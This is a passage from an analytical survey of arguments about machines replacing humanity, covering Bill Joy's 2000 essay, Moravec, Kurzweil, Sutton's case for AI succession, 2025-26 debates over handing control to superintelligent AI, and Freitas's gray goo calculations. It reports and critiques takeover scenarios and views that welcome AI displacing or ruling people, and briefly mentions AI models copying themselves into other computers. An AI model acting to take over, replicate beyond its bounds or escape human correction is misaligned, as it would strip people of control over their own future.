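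Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He concluded that the robots would "in no sense be our children". This is more an intuition than an argument, since Joy did not specify how much of a person could change before that person was gone. Moravec had raised the difficulty in high school, when he asked a classmate to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. It is hard to say at what point the humanness would disappear, but that doesn't prove that nothing is lost, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald.

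George Dyson objected to the title of Joy's essay. In a letter published in Wired's *Rants & Raves* in July 2000, he wrote, "We are not being replaced by machines; we are being incorporated into a machine." He thought this machine was too big, too different and perhaps too intelligent for people to understand, and that the future would need us more than ever. He also expected many of Kurzweil's hopes never to come true, and believed many of Kaczynski's fears already had.

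Dyson's letter describes the internet age well, but it gives no reason why the machine would keep needing human parts. Cities once incorporated horses too, and later stopped needing them. People who remained useful components could still lose control of their lives, which is one kind of displacement.

Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, took a more relaxed view in another of the letters. If machines one day transcended us, he wrote, "so be it", and our grandchildren, "whoever or whatever they are", would probably think the result was fine. They might, but this is weak evidence that the change would be good, because the survivors of almost any takeover can be content with it, especially if they were designed to be.

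### Warwick's warning and de Garis's war

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, made a similar forecast but took no comfort in it. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than humans would therefore dominate us. He imagined a world in 2050 where machines were in charge and kept people much as farmers keep livestock, a life that would be no better if we called the machines our children.

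Warwick's comparison with animals leaves out motive. Intelligence makes it possible to dominate others, but plenty of brilliant people have no wish to do so. Moravec's argument from selection could avoid this problem, because it does not depend on what the machines want. Warwick moved closer to Kurzweil's solution. He had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998 and later argued that people should upgrade themselves to keep up with machines.

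Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan during the 1990s, doubted that humanity would agree on whether to build its successors, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in the development of the universe, while "Terrans" would consider even a small risk of extermination unacceptable. As the machines came closer to being built, the Terrans would have to attack before it was too late, and the Cosmists would prepare for the attack. De Garis expected a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions of people. He sympathized with the Cosmists, but the prospect of the war troubled him.

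This forecast is weakest in assuming that people would divide into two armed camps before the machines arrived. If AI improves through thousands of ordinary products, there may be no obvious moment to start fighting, and many people would both worry about the machines and depend on them. But de Garis noticed that the builders of artilects would be deciding for everyone. Moravec's family comparison leaves this out, because parents normally decide to have a child only for themselves.

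### Dietrich's duty to build better successors

The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes further than Moravec and argues that replacing ourselves is a moral duty. *Homo sapiens 2.0* starts from the idea that people become moral by realizing that others matter as they themselves do. Dietrich calls this the "Copernican turn" because it resembles the discovery that the Earth is not the center of the universe. He argues that we have a duty to complete this turn, because when we fall short we do horrible things to each other and to other animals.

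Dietrich thinks humans can't complete it. Evolution gave us strong preferences for our relatives, our own group and mating, and he blames these for child abuse, racism and rape. Scientists dispute some of these explanations, especially the one for rape. He thinks art and science are still worth preserving, so he proposes building machines that have our good qualities but not our bad ones. Once they exist, he thinks humans should "exit, stage left" and let the machines replace them.

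The machines would need to feel sympathy, which requires consciousness. Dietrich admits that we are "clueless" about what produces consciousness. But he considers it virtually certain that any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, because humans are machines too and we got consciousness "for free". This doesn't follow. Human brains show that one kind of intelligent machine is conscious, but a computer could be just as intelligent and work very differently.

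Even if Dietrich were right about consciousness, a duty to build these machines would not support his conclusion that humans should disappear. Machines that had completed the Copernican turn would think that humans matter, and Dietrich himself says they wouldn't kill us. They might also help us behave better.

Natural selection creates a further problem for Dietrich's proposal. He blames our worst behavior on evolution and expects machines to be better because they lack an evolutionary past, but they would acquire one if they multiplied and competed. Selection could favor machines that put their own copies and allies first, and after enough generations the machines might have the same faults that had justified replacing us.

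### Sutton's defense of succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for his work on reinforcement learning, is among the most prominent recent defenders of succession from humans to AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allowed that the successors might be augmented humans instead of AIs.

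The first reason resembles Bostrom's case for a singleton, and the last is close to Warwick's, but Sutton encourages people to feel positive about the result. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed beings could understand themselves and build their successors deliberately, perhaps without making copies at all. Sutton thinks that we should be proud of starting this transition and that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring.

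Patel accepted the four steps but doubted that kinship was much comfort. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He also noted that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, so being open to change is no reason to accept every kind. He proposed giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children, so that they would be honest and refuse harmful requests.

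Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. He thought it was aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, and warned against feeling entitled because "we are here first". But he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people who object would get it anyway. And if kinship with AIs is only a matter of how we choose to see them, it can't be a reason to trust them with power.

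### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that counts Sutton among several influential people in AI who are untroubled that AI might displace humanity. Another is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who argued that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds.

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have far better experiences than ours. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction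 would be acceptable because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which learn from human writing.

Samuel replied that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge humanity from the point of view of the universe, but it is less effective against someone who sincerely values future machine minds more than human ones. A better reply to them may be that Faggella's comparison gives no reason to put out the first torch, since conscious machines could spread through the galaxy while humans kept the Earth. The comparison also assumes that AI can carry the flame, and the fact that AI learns from human writing does not show that it can.

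Both sides have tried to explain away their opponents' views. Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that certain organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the idea of succession might spread whether or not it is true. These explanations may be accurate, but replacement could be good or bad either way.

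In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the term misleads because many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of existing people, who had merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres sees this as another route to human extinction. The criticism applies to Kurzweil's position too, though it is much weaker if everyone can choose freely whether to change and those who decline can live on in safety.

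By late 2026, the argument had widened from whether humans should survive to whether they should stay in charge. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. People could live comfortably under such a ruler, but they would no longer be in charge and could not correct it if its values changed.

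Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports such a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support a handover, but says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. If so, a handover in the near future would not meet Sutton's condition that change be voluntary.

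## Bill Joy's essay and the danger of self-replication

Bill Joy thought Moravec might well be right that robots would replace humanity, and the prospect appalled him. When Wired published his essay in April 2000, Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped found in 1982. Before that he had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that spread through universities. Karin (2000) adds that he had co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of computers. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, Joy was still writing or speaking about the subject at least once a week six months after the essay appeared.

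### How Joy came to write the essay

Joy traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he and Ray Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument from an earlier panel. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or fuse with them, but Searle thought this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had considered such machines science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor and was shaken to hear him describe them as a near-term possibility. Searle's objection offered little reassurance, because machines could outbid or outnumber people without being conscious.

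Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was about machines taking over human decisions, and Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He then threatened more killings unless a newspaper printed his manifesto, and The Washington Post printed it. Kaczynski, writing as FC (1995), began the manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster.

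Joy believed the opposite about the Industrial Revolution, and one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage. He started handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they discovered who had written the passage. Around the same time, he found more passages to show them in Moravec's *Robot*. He flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

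News about hardware made the danger seem closer to Joy. He had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him years earlier that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for another 30 years and that by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also reread the literature on nanotechnology and found its dangers greater than he remembered.

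### Kaczynski, Moravec and Kurzweil compared

Joy drew on three writers who expected quite different things to happen.

| | Kaczynski | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | People drift into dependence on machines | Robot companies outbid people for resources | People merge with machines |
| What people lose | Control over their own lives | The means to stay alive | Their biological bodies |
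| Whether machines must multiply | No | Yes, if the pressure is to keep growing | No |
| The writer's attitude | Horror | Approval | Enthusiasm |

The passage by Kaczynski also describes a second possibility, in which a tiny elite controls the machines and the labor of the masses is no longer needed. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a milder one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A kind elite would look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who felt dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people in this last society might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. Materially, their lives would be much like those of Moravec's pensioners, though the two men disagreed about whether such a life would be worth having.

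Joy found *Robot* "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski's argument, but the books overlap mainly in how badly things could end for biological humans. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski later placed Joy among respectable people who worry mainly about physical disaster and machines supplanting humans. He distinguished these fears from his own concern about the damage that technology does to human dignity.

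### What Joy changed in Moravec's argument

Joy quoted Moravec fairly, including the lines about how taxes could give humans some breathing room, but called the passage a "textbook dystopia". Moravec saw robots replacing people as a change of generations, while Joy thought humans were designing their own extinction and should ask whether to continue.

Joy also attributes the danger to a different kind of competition. After the quotation, he says almost nothing more about robot companies bidding for land and energy. He worries instead about human companies competing for profit, which drives them to develop new technologies before anyone has understood the risks. Moravec expects competition to push people out once the robots exist, whereas Joy sees it as a reason companies will build the robots.

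Joy based his argument on self-replication instead of the market. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots too small to see) share a "dangerous amplifying factor" because each can make copies of itself, so one bot can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. This greatly widened the argument, since a microbe or a nanobot can multiply without any intelligence. It also shortened the time available, because the taxes Moravec proposed might hold back robot companies for generations but could not hold back a plague.

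Joy had spent much of his career working on computer networks, where runaway copying was already a familiar problem. He thought that on a network it could at worst disable a machine or shut down the network, but that in the physical world it could do far more harm. That contrast was clearer in 2000 than it is now, when AI models can copy themselves and break into other computers.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

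Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR, with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century. A nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programs. Governments developed most of these weapons in military laboratories, while companies were developing GNR for sale. Joy expected that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse GNR with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

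Small groups matter because there are so many of them. If ten governments could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 1 percent a year. If a million individuals had the same power, and each was a thousand times less likely than a government to use it, the chance would be about 63 percent a year. A lone attacker, who may have nothing to lose, may also be harder to deter than a government with cities and citizens that an enemy can threaten in return.

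An individual, however willing, normally can't do as much damage as a state. Self-replication could remove that limit, because the attacker has to make only the first copy. One gram of a self-replicating material becomes more than a ton after 20 doublings.

Joy took his example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

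Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough is too strong, because somebody still has to build the first copy. Even someone who knew a nanobot's complete design would need a machine that could put the atoms in place, and a self-copying robot would need something like a factory with full closure. A virus comes closest to Joy's description because the cells it infects supply the materials, energy and machinery to copy it. His argument about small groups is therefore most convincing for genetics and least convincing for robotics, even though the essay's title refers to robots.

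### Runaway copying does not require evolution

Joy moves between two dangers, evolution and uncontrolled self-replication, without separating them. His examples of antibiotic-resistant bacteria and robots that make "evolved copies" of themselves involve evolution, but a bot could multiply out of control without evolving.

Runaway replication requires only a machine that can copy itself from the materials around it. Every copy can be identical, so it doesn't need the heritable differences and many generations that displacement by natural selection requires. One of the smallest self-copying nanobots proposed would need about 109 doublings to convert all the carbon in living things into nanobots, while the gene in Yudkowsky's example needed 768 generations to spread.

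The two dangers also call for different precautions. Encrypting a nanobot's instructions would prevent it from evolving, but if the original design could eat forests, perfect copies could too. Requiring every copy to include a part from a locked warehouse would stop runaway growth, but not selection among machines whose owners kept supplying the part.

Freitas and Merkle expect that safe nanomachines could be simpler than von Neumann's constructor, because they would have to copy themselves but would not have to survive mutations. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularized nanotechnology, later gave a reason why most machines would not evolve even if nobody took precautions. As Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* summarizes it, a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small changes that are not coordinated with each other. Living bodies do this well;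 if a bone grows longer, the muscles and skin grow to fit. In a gearbox, a thicker shaft jams unless the hole in the bearing widens by the same amount. If each change happened by chance once in a million copies, both would happen together only once in a trillion.

Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* points out a gap in Drexler's argument. Evolution changes the instructions for building a system, and the body has to work only after it is built. If a single number in the instructions set the width of both the shaft and the hole, a random increase in that number would widen both, and the shaft would still fit. Drexler's argument is a good reason to think machines would not evolve by accident under ordinary engineering practice, but it is less reassuring about machines whose designers want them to adapt.

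### Whether an intelligent robot would soon become a species

Joy thought computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it would be "only a small step to a robot species". He gave no argument for this step, perhaps because humans are intelligent and also reproduce. But the two abilities are separate. Bacteria reproduce without thinking, and so do the simple mechanical replicators that, according to Freitas and Merkle, people have built since the 1950s. These devices, some of them made of LEGO, put copies together from ready-made components.

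Before an intelligent robot could reproduce without human help, it would need a whole economy of machines that could make everything required to build more of themselves. Even clever robots would take time to build one. The step from intelligence to self-replication is small for software, so Joy's claim fits AI models much better than the robots he was writing about.

Joy also cited a 1996 discovery as a hint that self-replication might be more common, and harder to control, than people thought. Chemists had found a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up the production of copies of itself. But the chemists supplied each new chain in two ready-made pieces, which the peptide only helped to join. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* objected at the time that such peptides were still very far from self-copying machines.

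Joy had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, and he took his limited success as a warning that people overestimate their ability to design things. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot economy would work as its designers intended. It is also a reason to doubt that one would arrive suddenly, because a robot that had to make thousands of parts correctly, with nobody there to repair it, could fail in thousands of ways.

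### Drexler's gray goo

The most extreme case of runaway replication is gray goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. He also warned that artificial bacteria able to digest almost anything could spread on the wind and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

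The artificial plants would displace real ones by taking their sunlight, much as Moravec's robots would take people's energy, while the artificial bacteria would eat living things directly. Drexler noted that "gray goo" need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that replicators could wipe out life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. The general fear was much older. Freitas and Merkle list writers from every decade since the 1910s who imagined self-copying machines getting out of control.

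Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about 20 years. He added that gray goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident".

### How quickly gray goo could consume the biosphere

Joy's essay helped prompt the first careful calculation of the danger. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, started with the smallest machine he thought could copy itself. It had two molecular arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms. Each arm could place about a million molecules per second, so he estimated that the machine could make a copy in about 100 seconds.

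The world's living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. If nothing slowed their replication, the descendants of a single machine could use up all that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. Unlimited exponential growth always reaches enormous totals quickly. The descendants of a bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every 20 minutes would outweigh all life on Earth in about 34 hours if they never ran out of food. Real bacteria soon run out, because each kind can live on only certain foods and in certain conditions.

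Freitas's replicators would also face practical limits. Drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second, they would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, but a laboratory accident would presumably happen in one place. Some existing designs for nanomachines need so much sulfur that collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though an engineer might design around this.

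Heat would be a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanobots would release about 100 million joules, roughly what it takes to break and remake strong chemical bonds. Nearly all of this heat comes in the last few doublings, when most of the copying takes place. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. The shortest time for the last doubling is therefore:

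t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released in the last doubling, R is the Earth's radius and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. S is the power the Earth receives from the Sun, ε measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At 285 K, 4 degrees warmer than the starting temperature in this simple model, the Earth would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Freitas's figures imply that E is about 5 × 10²³ joules, so the last doubling would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds.

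| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | About 20 months |
| 27°C | About 4 months |
| 100°C | About 12 days |
| 227°C | About 3 days |
| 1,727°C | About 17 minutes |

The two-hour estimate requires the last doubling to take 100 seconds. By the same formula, that would heat the surface to about 3,400°C, burning the nanobots' food and destroying the nanobots. Freitas says the whole process would take 20 months if the Earth warmed by 4 degrees. But by his own rule, the earlier doublings slowed by heat would add about another 20 months, making the total more than three years.

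The heat limit is useful because satellites could detect the warming while most of the biosphere was still intact. It does not by itself save anyone, since a planet heated to 100°C is dead whether or not the nanobots finish eating it. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that copying releases 100 million joules of heat per kilogram. If copying released a thousand times less heat, which Drexler considered possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and even plants release more than a third as much heat as he assumed for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

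### Nanobots in the air

In another, less reassuring scenario from Freitas, "gray dust" would float in the air, take its carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. The smallest type that could survive ultraviolet light would copy itself in about 46 minutes. In theory, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and practically all of it about three and a half hours later.

Growth would then slow sharply because the dust would shade itself. Freitas suggested clearing the dust with non-replicating nanobots that would drag fine nets through the air. A million launch sites would each need 88 kilograms of them, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. This could work only if somebody had built the 88,000 tons of defenders beforehand. Joy distrusted defenses of this kind, and had warned in his essay that a nanotechnological shield might malfunction like an overactive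 immune system and attack the biosphere.

Gray dust might also be impossible to build. It would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains very little else. In a mailing-list post, Hal Finney (2000) called this "pretty questionable", since most large designs for nanomachines needed some heavier elements.

Freitas thought that nanobots able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise purely by accident. They would have to digest thousands of different substances, survive outdoors and find their own energy, and engineers would need years of deliberate effort to build them. His paper is therefore strong evidence against Joy's scenario of a simple laboratory accident, but much weaker evidence against the possibility of a deliberate attack, because an attacker could choose many release sites and design the nanobots to avoid detection.

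### Nanotechnology without free-living replicators

Drexler himself came to see gray goo as a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper on how to build things from molecules without self-replicating machines. Its main point, as Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that systems that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient.

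The alternative is a factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, whose molecular machines stay fixed in place. They pass small parts to larger machines, which combine them into products. Such a factory could make the parts for a second factory if somebody ordered it to, so production could still grow exponentially. But the machines inside it could not move about, feed on natural materials or copy themselves. An assembler that operated on its own would have to carry its own computer, power supply and chemical plant, which a manufacturer would have no use for.

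Freitas and Merkle describe a similar method in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number repeatedly until the surfaces are full. The arms need parts, power and computer signals from outside, so cutting off any of the three stops them. A device can therefore multiply quickly without being able to escape. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* concludes that self-replication is a poor test of danger. For example, every soybean plant can reproduce, and by 2000 more than half of the world's soybeans were genetically engineered, but farmers do not have to deal with soybeans spreading out of control.

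Kurzweil doubted that nanotechnology could do without free-living replicators. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post, reports his view that the move away from them was largely political and that people might still need them to fight malicious ones. Freitas's nets are a partial answer, since their defenders cannot copy themselves. By his formula, if a defender can disable a replicator in 10 seconds and the replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can stop them from increasing. The defenders would still have to arrive before the replicators became too numerous.

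Fixed factories greatly reduce the risk of an accident but do little to prevent misuse. In the 2004 article, Drexler called gray goo "an obsolete distraction" but insisted that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. He worried more that somebody would use it to make powerful weapons that did not replicate. Someone with a sufficiently advanced factory might also try to build the free-living replicators that its designers had avoided.

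By late 2026 nobody had built either kind of system. Joy had expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable by about 2010 and assemblers to follow by about 2020, but computers still run on silicon. Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organization, described the technology Drexler had in mind by then as arrays of tiny devices that guide reactive molecules. Its notes of a conversation with him distinguished this from the technology he had written about in 1986. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is a branch of materials science that has little to do with either technology. No known law of physics rules out gray goo, but engineers lack the tools to make it.

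Biologists already work with things that can copy themselves outside the laboratory. Bacteria and viruses find their own materials and energy, and laboratories can alter their genes. Because microbes mutate, an engineered one that escaped could evolve as it spread, whereas Drexler's machines probably could not.

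## Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

Joy wanted people to stop the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics before it produced something that could copy itself out of control. This meant not seeking some of the knowledge needed to make the most dangerous inventions. He called this relinquishment and considered it the only realistic choice, having rejected leaving the Earth and building defensive shields.

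### Why Joy rejected escape and shields

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who admitted that people called him an optimist, gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving. Some people had proposed escaping the danger by settling other star systems as soon as possible, using probes that copy themselves along the way. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind. He also suspected that our problems would follow us. Moravec's scenario supports this suspicion, because its most dangerous machines live in space.

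Joy compared defensive shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard discussions of the plan, thought local defenses might stop all but a few percent of missiles, at vast expense, but he called a shield for the whole country nonsense. Letting a few weapons through matters even more when they can multiply. If a shield destroys 99 percent of a million replicators, the remaining 10,000 need fewer than seven doublings to return to a million.

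Joy also thought that shields against GNR would come too late and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The claim about side effects is plausible for a shield of nanobots that roams the biosphere, but much too strong as a general rule. Vaccines and air filters protect people from disease and are far less dangerous than a plague.

### The model of the weapons treaties

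Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without demanding anything in return. These weapons took an enormous effort to develop, but other countries or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was creating threats to itself by working on them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

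Joy took a warning from the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project had begun out of fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States proposed that countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Joy concluded that an arms race is very hard to end once it begins, so people should give up dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics early.

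Joy thought it would be difficult but possible to check that everyone complied. Checking would be harder the more forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Inspectors would have to monitor computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would need new ways to protect their trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

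Joy admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons in 1945. Military and commercial nuclear work were fairly easy to separate, governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories, and bomb tests released radioactivity that instruments could measure. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics did not divide clearly into civil and military uses, and companies everywhere were developing them for sale. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom that inspections would bring.

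The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker model than Joy suggested. He wanted a similar verification system on a much larger scale, but the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because they might expose companies' secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suits Joy's purpose better because its inspectors already visit ordinary commercial plants, whose products have both peaceful and military uses. But chemicals don't multiply, so a country needs a large hidden stockpile of nerve gas to fight a war, while one hidden vial of a virus might be enough to start an epidemic.

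### Whether competition makes restraint impossible

Moravec answered Joy in person at a symposium at Stanford University on April 1, 2000. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000), an eyewitness report, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800 people. Joy had argued that small groups could develop these technologies without special materials. Moravec replied that this made the possibility of stopping them "essentially zero". Companies also had a powerful reason to continue, since a firm that makes one process slightly better can grow at a competitor's expense. He recalled a slogan from the late 1980s, when American industries were losing ground to Japan: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

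If competition defeats every restriction, it also defeats Moravec's own plan for protecting humans. He wanted communities to tax robot companies heavily and build laws into their software, but a company without these burdens could grow faster. Countries have also given up profitable products before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, which made this much easier than giving up a technology with no replacement. The chance that a restriction will succeed therefore depends on how much competitors would lose by accepting it, and it can be well above zero.

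Moravec also expected defenses to evolve. He said the first living things had no immune systems and acquired them only after other organisms began to eat them. He thought an engineered disease might do considerable damage, but that the world would then mobilize a thousand times as many people against it as had created it. People might also escape such diseases by becoming machines.

Moravec was right that defenses improve in response to attacks, but Joy was worried about attacks that leave no time to respond. Immune systems evolved because organisms without them died while others survived to reproduce. Defenses that improve this way would come too late if the first attack killed nearly everyone. Having many defenders does not always make up for lost time either. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case would become a billion in 90 days. In 2020 vaccine makers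 worked exceptionally fast, yet mass vaccinations began about 11 months after the coronavirus's genome was published, and more than a million people died in the meantime.

### How much research to give up

Kurzweil accepted much more of Joy's warning. In *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were technically impossible. He said he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology to give up.

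Kaczynski wanted society to abandon all modern technology, which Kurzweil considered neither desirable nor possible. Kurzweil thought giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, would fail too, because nanotechnology comes from many unrelated projects to make things smaller. He also argued that a broad ban would deny treatments to the sick and drive research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the deadly expertise.

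Kurzweil instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which replicators have to receive their instructions from a secure central server and can't multiply if it stops transmitting. Regulation, police surveillance and defenses against particular technologies would provide further protection.

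Kurzweil took Joy to be calling for a halt to broad fields, but Joy's essay refers only to "certain" genetic, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) technologies and never identifies them. That omission is the biggest gap in Joy's proposal, because nobody can inspect a laboratory for forbidden work without knowing what is forbidden.

Kurzweil's point about underground research is stronger for some technologies than for others. A secret project can't openly hire experts, publish results or order equipment. These are serious obstacles to building a self-copying factory, but smaller ones to altering a virus.

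He used computer viruses as a test of whether defenses work. Some people had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated their damage at less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. They probably would, but computer viruses are an easy test because the owner of an infected computer can disconnect it, erase it and restore the files from a backup. Nobody can do that with a person or a forest. Low average damage also doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since a technology might do almost no harm for 99 years and cause one in the hundredth.

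At the Stanford symposium, Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. According to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded half an hour later that pursuing every kind of research at full speed was probably naive.

### Whether restraint would disarm responsible people

Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000) is a much more hostile reply. Its author, the philosopher Max More, belonged to a movement that wanted people to overcome their biological limits through technology. He argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. Six billion people, he argued, would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. The world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

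Max More thought that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster while working on defenses. He accepted Kurzweil's fine-grained rules for preventing accidents, but pointed out that reckless or malicious developers would ignore them.

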